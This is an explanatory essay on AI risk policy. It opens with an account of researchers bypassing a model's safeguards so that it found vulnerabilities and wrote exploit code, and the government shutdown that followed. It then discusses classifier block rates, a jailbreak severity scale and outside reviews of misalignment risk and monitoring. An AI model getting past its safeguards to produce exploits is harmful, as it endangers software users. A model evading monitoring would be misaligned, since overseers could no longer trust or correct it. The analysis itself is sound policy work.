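Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies did the same that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw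 the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat.

At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

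David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. He denied any link to an earlier dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and overconfidence.

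Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

WIRED reported on June 17 that the administration wanted safeguards that were impossible to circumvent, which is a much larger demand than fixing one known jailbreak. Anthropic had already answered a demand of that kind in a statement on June 12. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the company admitted people could jailbreak Fable 5 and said that probably no developer could currently make a model perfectly robust.

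Talks in Washington on June 15 ended without any discussion of lifting the restrictions, according to AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026). But the two sides reportedly started work on a joint risk framework on June 18, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. The next day President Trump said in an interview that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

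Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Whether or not the administration had ever wanted safeguards that nobody could circumvent, it accepted safeguards that fell short of that.

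### What 99 percent means

The figure covers one technique and does not cover methods that nobody has reported. Even for that technique, a block rate of "over 99 percent" means that repeated attempts may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation is pessimistic because Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterward, and 99 blocked requests make a noticeable pattern. The company also says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

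The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose programmers send a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. It would miss one dangerous request and block about 20,000 harmless ones. To catch the last dangerous request, the company would have to lower the classifier's threshold for blocking, and might then block tens of thousands more harmless ones.

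Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that government researchers tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong". The same researchers had tested the old safeguards, and Anthropic says they thought equally well of those.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. On this account, Amazon's researchers had got past the classifiers only in the safety margin, where they block routine defensive work as a precaution, and had not reached the abilities that made Mythos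 5 dangerous.

Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that its contents did not seem to justify anything like the government's reaction. Moussouris thought the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. Moussouris had been shown the report by Anthropic, but many other cybersecurity experts who had seen it also considered the shutdown an overreaction, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the government's move "simply cartoonish". Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

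The government's case is better than these comments suggest. Officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. A small failure is some evidence that larger ones are possible, and a reason to check the other safeguards even if nothing dangerous has got through. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also supports the government's case, since it implies that some prompts will bring out any dangerous behaviour left in a model.

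The two sides disagreed about how much a minor jailbreak reveals about the chance of a major one. Some evidence favoured Anthropic, since by June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But expert testers were still looking, three weeks is a short time to search, and the public had no access to the model for most of it. The evidence available in June supported a quick repair and further testing much better than it supported a complete shutdown at a few hours' notice. Proof that a hostile group was already using the jailbreak would have strengthened the government's case, but officials published none.

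### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Engineers have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for years to rate flaws in ordinary software. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

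| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
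| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

Assessors may raise the level the formula gives if they think it understates the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, it would have scored highly because it would have given attackers a way into a great many computers. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker would gain nothing.

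The scale resembles the definition of risk in Guide 51. Capability gain is mostly about severity, while ease of weaponization and discoverability are mostly about probability. If every model that Anthropic tested could do what Amazon's bypass made possible, the bypass had zero capability gain and was CJS-0.

That answer is convenient for Anthropic, and a weakness in the scale could make it convenient for other companies too. The scale compares each jailbreak with what attackers can already get elsewhere. If five companies release models that people can jailbreak to write the same dangerous program, each company can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero. Every score may be correct, yet attackers are better off than if all five had been careful. Measuring the added risk is sensible when deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government deciding how much risk to accept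 from the whole industry also needs to know the total risk.

### Zero for the gravest capabilities

For most kinds of misuse, requiring a model to prevent every case would do more harm than good. A question about a weakness in a program may come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it, and a classifier often can't tell which. Blocking every such question would hurt the engineer but barely hinder the criminal, who could use another model. The June shutdown hurt defenders in this way, because they lost Fable 5 while other models that could find the same vulnerabilities stayed on sale.

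The case for requiring zero successful attacks is much stronger when a single one could kill thousands of people. Suppose attackers make ten million attempts a year and one in a million succeeds, which gives ten successes a year. Ten insulting poems would be a trivial harm to accept for a useful product, but even one attack that shut down a power grid in winter would be intolerable.

Better classifiers can make that number very small. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system that screens all traffic with a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity, then sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The system adds only about 1 percent to the compute required, and at the time of publication nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. But failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A government that requires safeguards nobody could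 ever circumvent is in practice banning the product, because no company can demonstrate that its safeguards meet that standard.

For the gravest capabilities, a ban may be the right policy. Guide 51 puts removing a hazard ahead of guarding against it, and a classifier only guards against it. A developer can remove the hazard from a public product by never training the model on the dangerous knowledge, if that is possible, or by withholding the capable model from the public, as Anthropic did with the less protected form of Mythos 5. Neither method is perfect, because a model may infer what it was never taught, and a private model may be stolen. Still, a regulator can reasonably demand that a public model be unable to help build a biological weapon, even if that makes it a worse biology tutor.

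Hacking is harder to treat this way, because finding a flaw takes the same ability whether the user wants to exploit it or repair it. Removing that ability from Fable 5 would have protected software from Fable 5's users, but it would also have left more flaws for everyone else to find. The government could have openly accepted that tradeoff by deciding that no public model should have Mythos-level hacking ability, whatever its safeguards. Instead, it let Fable 5 return with the ability intact and a better classifier as a safeguard.

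## Acceptable risk: how the level is set and who sets it

The US government let Fable 5 return with a classifier that still missed some attacks, and it never said how many missed attacks would have been too many. Regulators of mines, factories and power stations routinely have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Britain's regulators have published an unusually full account of how they decide, using a method that dates back to a rock fall in a coal mine.

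### The Edwards case

A miner named Edwards died when part of an underground road collapsed. The National Coal Board, which ran the mines, had to keep the road secure as far as was reasonably practicable, and it argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a safety measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

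Asquith's test favours safety. Suppose a row of props costs £1,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £900. An owner who only compared the two figures would leave the props out, but a court applying the test would probably require them, because £1,000 is not grossly more than £900. The burden of proving gross disproportion also falls on the owner rather than the miner's family.

Parliament wrote "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and engineers call the idea ALARP. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a British magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predated the Act. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, relies on the case anyway, but acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a disproportion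 gross.

### Three bands of risk

ALARP sets the point at which an owner can stop spending on safety, but some activities may be too dangerous even after the owner has done everything practicable. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable, which he thought should be based on public opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

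| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it regularly |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

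Unlike Guide 51, HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further when possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". In Guide 51's terms, both of the lower bands can count as acceptable. HSE's distinction is still useful because it makes permission to run a tolerable risk temporary.

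The upper limits are loose. A worker who ran a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year for 40 years would have about a 4 percent chance of being killed by the job, roughly 40 times the risk that Justice Stevens, in the Benzene decision, thought a reasonable person might call significant. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite", since it set them for the activities that are hardest to control, so most employers find ALARP more demanding. In 1999–2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, and one service worker in 389,000.

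HSE also departs from its own risk thresholds when people have other reasons for concern. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, well inside the lowest band, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk was low. The public evidently expected more care from companies that take other people's children out to sea.

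HSE has a separate limit for accidents at major industrial sites that could kill many people at once. It treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers decided that it was barely tolerable after improvements.

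### The price of preventing a death

To compare a risk with the cost of removing it, officials put a price on preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. The figure applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people, not to saving a particular person in danger. If 100,000 people would each pay about £17 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £1.7 million to prevent one expected death.

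HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* includes an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE worked the example with values from 2003. With the current value, and counting deaths only, the benefit of eliminating the risk is:

20 × £2,264,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £11,320

The law requires the owner to spend more than this, up to the point of gross disproportion. HSE multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor", which grows with the risk and is unlikely to exceed ten for an explosion of this kind, so the owner might have to spend up to about £113,000. Counting injuries would raise the figure. In HSE's original version, injuries added nearly 40 percent to the value of the deaths.

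No formula determines the factor. At the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of up to three for workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones, and its inspectors still use similar rules of thumb. At a factor of two, the chemical company would have to spend only about £23,000. So an engineer could agree with every other number in the calculation and still disagree with HSE about whether the plant was safe enough.

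The explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over 25 years, which is why the figure for protecting 20 lives is as low as £113,000. HSE doesn't let a company rely on the calculation alone. If comparable plants all have a relief valve, for example, the company must fit one or something at least as effective, whatever the calculation shows. A company also can't justify a risk in the top band by what safety measures would cost, whether that is a little or a lot.

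### Comparison with what already exists

A regulator can avoid putting a monetary value on deaths by comparing a new product with the one it would replace. French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the equivalent existing one. When a machine takes over a person's job, the regulator compares it with the person. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that officials should license automated driving only if it was expected to do less harm than human drivers. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

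A driverless car may meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose all drivers cause an average of ten deaths per billion miles, but careful and competent drivers cause six. A driverless car that causes eight would meet the German standard and fail the British one. The German standard therefore allows a product that would save lives if it replaced all human driving, but would put a careful driver who switched to it in more danger. The British standard seems fairer for a product that people can choose individually.

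An overall comparison can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Driverless cars might save many drivers but kill more cyclists than human drivers do, and those cyclists gain nothing. Human error is also a poor guide to the errors of software that runs in millions of places. When one doctor misremembers a dose, another may catch it. Singhal notes that a model merges judgements that would normally pass through several people into one set of weights, so a flaw can reach every deployment at once. A model that matches the average doctor's error rate could therefore still cause harm on a scale that no single doctor could.

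In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had already found acceptable balances between risk and benefit through trial and error, so accident statistics and economic data would reveal them. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit people received from activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them. He also estimated that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

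The weak point in Starr's theory is the assumption that people approve of the risks they live with. They may not know about them, or may have no alternative. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested the assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. They also saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits, though Starr's theory would predict one if society had already struck the right balance.

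The study supported Starr on one point, because the risks participants called acceptable rose with the benefits. Their answers also depended on qualities that a count of deaths leaves out. The study covered nine of these, such as whether people choose a risk and how much they dread it, and the nine reduced to two underlying dimensions.

The answers from these 76 people are evidence against treating existing risk as proof of consent, although members of one organisation cannot represent a country and people may ask for more safety in a questionnaire than they would pay for in a shop. If a regulator set the limit for a new chemical according to how many people old chemicals killed, it would repeat past mistakes.

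### Who takes the risk and who gains

A dam endangers the people in the valley below it, while people far away get the water and electricity. HSE used this example in 1988 to show that society moves risks around when it regulates them. Adding up costs and benefits hides this, since a large enough gain to distant customers can outweigh any number of deaths in the valley.

Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, calls this objection "the separateness of persons". Someone may reasonably accept a painful operation to avoid a worse illness later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. It doesn't follow that we may harm one person to benefit a stranger. Keating compares cost-benefit analysis with two other standards. One requires precautions that make an activity safe, and the other requires every feasible precaution, even if it costs more than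 the harm it prevents.

HSE's upper limits partly address this problem because they protect each person regardless of the benefit to others. HSE says it doesn't rely on weighing costs and benefits alone because that method sets no upper bound on risk. It also rejects a purely technological standard, which would require every company to use the best available equipment, so that even a furniture maker would need the clean rooms of a medicine factory.

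HSE's figures also show why a company might set its acceptable risk too high. A fatal accident at work costs £2,264,000, of which the victim and the victim's family bear about £2 million and the employer only £111,200. An employer that counted only its own losses would value a worker's life at about a twentieth of the official figure. In the chemical plant example, the benefit of eliminating the explosion would fall from £11,320 to £556.

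Consent is a harder problem. A worker in a dangerous trade has some choice and is paid for the risk. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may have neither, which is one reason HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter. HSE concluded that only public discussion, elected representatives and the courts could settle such questions. Losing a vote on the plant is not the same as agreeing to it, but if every neighbour could veto every risk, nobody could build a road or fly an aeroplane over a town. A fair system can still limit each person's risk, tell people what it is and consider their objections seriously.

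### Uncertain numbers and rare disasters

The chemical plant calculation gives an answer to the nearest pound, but the chance of an explosion is a guess informed by engineering. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 in 100,000, the £113,000 limit becomes £1.13 million. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and asks companies to vary them and see whether the conclusion changes. It describes its limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, says that users do not always treat the limits that way.

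Rough estimates are useful when the cost is far from the ceiling. A £5,000 valve is clearly worth fitting at this plant even if the estimate is ten times too high, because the ceiling would still be £11,320. A £100,000 valve is close enough to the estimated ceiling that the company and the regulator could argue for years without the calculation settling the matter.

The risk of a disaster that has never happened is much harder to estimate, because engineers have no record of accidents to check their estimates against. Limits on individual risk can also be badly misleading for such disasters. Suppose a technology had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Each person's risk would be at the edge of HSE's lowest band, where HSE would usually ask for nothing more. But the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, and at the official value of preventing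 a death, eliminating the risk would be worth about £18 billion a year, even without a disproportion factor.

The limit for accidents with many deaths gives a very different answer. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of people killed, one in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths becomes about one in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. HSE offers that limit only for large industrial sites, and nobody could show that any technology meets a figure so small. When probabilities are this uncertain, HSE gives more weight to how bad the consequences could be and demands stricter precautions as the uncertainty grows. It considers a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk. This policy is sensible, but people must still decide how much benefit to give up to avoid a disaster whose probability nobody knows, as AI regulators and companies now have to.

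### Europe's rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the idea of acceptable risk but doesn't define it with a number. Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or work as safety components in machinery. Their providers must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Guide 51 gives much the same order.

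The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products that already need safety approval. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Taken literally, "as far as technically feasible" is stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) criticised similar wording in an early draft of the Act. It argued that reducing risk "as far as possible" was unworkable and preferred a test of reasonableness. It also argued that regulators and affected people should have a say in what was acceptable.

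The European Commission had already challenged Britain on the same point, claiming that "reasonably practicable" gave employers an excuse that European law on workplace safety did not allow. In Britain's defence, HSE argued that some other countries wrote their laws in absolute terms and let their courts apply them flexibly. Britain put the flexibility in the law itself, and it won in the EU's Court of Justice in 2007. European courts may well read Article 9 flexibly too, but until they do, a company cannot be sure how much spending is enough.

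Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory that makes one of the most capable models defines "systemic risk tiers" based on measurable capabilities. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable, and goes ahead with the model only if it is. Signatories choose their own criteria but have to justify them to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

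### Thresholds for the most capable models

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting from a risk threshold, a number that states how much risk is too much. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

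An invented example shows why a risk threshold is attractive but hard to use. Suppose a government will accept at most one extra biological attack a century because of a model, or 0.01 a year. A company estimates that ten groups try to carry out such an attack each year, and that the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The extra risk is 10 × 0.005, or 0.05 attacks a year, five times the limit. But if only one group is trying, the extra risk is 0.005, half the limit. Nobody knows how many groups are trying, and the company can't find out by testing its model.

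Researchers can test a model's capability by giving biology students a harmless version of a laboratory task and seeing whether the model helps them finish it, but they can't tell from the result how much danger follows. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore suggested using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Companies would define an acceptable level of risk, use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They considered regulators the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level of risk, and thought that level should play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates became more reliable.

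The proposal answers the objection about false precision fairly well. A risk estimate may be too rough to decide whether to release a model but still good enough to show that a capability threshold is much too high. The proposal also requires a company to say what it is trying to prevent and how often it would accept it happening.

Later guidance has adopted parts of the idea. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) tells developers to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate. It cites advice from the US standards agency NIST that development should stop safely when risks are unacceptable, for example when "catastrophic risks are present". That phrase doesn't specify a level of risk either, and read strictly, it would stop all work on any model with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

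*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that new safety practices for AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. In the established process, an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses its risks and compares them with those criteria. The paper also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer without such a list can't know the total risk, whatever threshold it chooses.

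### What the companies promise

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for their most capable models in 2025. Most of the measures were voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, but the developers still set the limits in them.

Those limits are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with a dangerous level of capability. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't give a probability. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" that call for extra protection. Meta commits to going ahead only if catastrophic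 risks are "within acceptable levels" (quoted in Singhal), and Meta decides what is acceptable. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry require a strong argument that systems able to act and deceive with moderate skill will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

The companies can also change their limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a change may be an honest correction, since the first thresholds were guesses about models that didn't exist yet. But when the company that wants to release a model also revises the thresholds, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is correcting a mistake or making release easier.

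In November 2026, Singhal argued that these frameworks provide security but do not establish safety. Singhal objects both to who sets the limits and to the fact that a framework covers only the model, while risk arises from the model together with its users, tools and the organisations that deploy it. A company could follow its framework fully while the whole system remained dangerous. Even the categories for biological and cyber weapons, which are about harm, measure what a model can do and how tightly the developer contains it.

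Singhal adds that safety engineers can stop when the residual risk is acceptable, although they may have to reassess it later. Defending a model against attackers who keep learning has no such stopping point, so the owner has to pick one. On this view, laws that require companies to publish and follow their frameworks make the problem worse, because they give legal force to limits the companies chose.

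Singhal's main point is right, but a company's own judgement can be a reasonable place to start. Under the Edwards test, the mine owner also makes the first calculation, but the owner bears the burden of proof and a court can reject the answer. A developer's framework would come much closer to showing acceptable risk if someone outside the company could examine the evidence and refuse permission. The law that Singhal criticises at least gives outsiders a written promise to hold the company to.

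### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review has begun on a small scale. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning the chance that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this on a chain of claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Because these ratings are in words rather than numbers, two readers could both agree with Anthropic while one had in mind a chance of 1 in 50 and the other 1 in 10,000.

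Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but disagreed about why. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

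This disagreement matters more than the agreement. A risk that is low because a model is weak will rise as models improve, and companies are working hard to improve them. A finding that a weak model poses little risk may be correct, but it is no reason to build a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions after seeing Anthropic's comments.

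Two weeks later METR published a more thorough examination, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, in which case the warning should already have been triggered.

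For this examination, METR saw a private version of the report and a great deal of other confidential data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described the important redactions as well as it could. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but it falls well short of HSE's principle that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about it.

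### Outside testing and the fear of capture

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. Companies would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

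David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had defended the restrictions on Fable 5, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that established companies gain control of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The worry is reasonable, because a $20 million testing programme would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue but could put a small competitor out of business. Officials without their own experts might also copy the largest companies' frameworks, and those companies would then still be deciding how much risk everyone else must accept.

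A law could deal with the first problem by exempting developers whose models are far from the most capable. The second depends on who sets the thresholds and who can overrule them. Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be unnecessary in an ordinary attempt to keep out competitors. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still benefit from writing the rules, so the people who design the law should address Sacks's objection.

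British nuclear regulation is one precedent. In 1992 HSE worked under a commission whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, so both industry and the people at risk had a say in general policy. But the law barred the commission from telling HSE what to do in any particular licensing or enforcement case. Under a similar rule for AI, companies could argue about where the limits should be but could not decide whether their own models met them. Anthropic would not have had its veto over METR's October review.

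## Stating safety as a probability, and how much testing that takes

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can show that a product meets it. When failures depend partly on chance, no amount of testing can show that a harm will never happen. Testing can support the weaker claim that, for a stated use and operating profile, the probability of a stated harm per use is at most p, with confidence c. Leaving out any part of this claim can make a product look safer than it is.

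### The parts of the claim

Driverless taxis show why a safety claim should specify which harm it covers. Companies that run them usually report crashes, but Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a passenger can come to harm in a car that hits nothing. If a taxi drops someone off on a deserted road at night, the trip still counts as crash-free. Yarin and Anand both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, where protecting passengers was a separate job from preventing collisions.

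"Per use" needs a definition too. An AI agent may take 50 actions to complete one request, so a one-in-a-million chance of harm per action is about a one-in-20,000 chance per request. The operating profile also matters. If a car has driven only in Phoenix, its record provides little evidence of how safely it drives on ice.

Here p is the upper limit the maker claims for the probability of harm, and society or a regulator has to decide whether it is low enough. The confidence c reflects how much evidence there is for that claim. Ten tests without a failure and ten million both give an observed harm rate of zero, but only the ten million provide much evidence about a rare harm.

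### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a product causes harm with probability p on each use, and testers draw independent tests from its operating profile. The chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence c that the true rate is below p, testers need enough tests that a product with a rate of p or worse would get through them all with a probability of at most 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c and solving for n gives:

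n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At 95 percent confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, 600 tests without a failure support an upper limit on p of about 3/600, or one in 200.

| Highest harm rate claimed | Tests needed without a failure, at 95% confidence | Expected harms in a billion uses at that rate |
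|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

A product that passes three million tests without a failure could still harm 1,000 people in a billion uses. A popular chatbot may get more than a billion uses in a day. Whether 1,000 harms are too many depends on how severe they are.

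A confidence of 95 percent means that a product with a failure rate of p or worse would fail at least once in at least 95 of every 100 such series of tests. It doesn't mean that the product has a 95 percent chance of being safe. A company could exploit the difference by testing many versions. If it tested 20 versions whose true failure rate was exactly one in a million, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of them got through three million tests without a failure.

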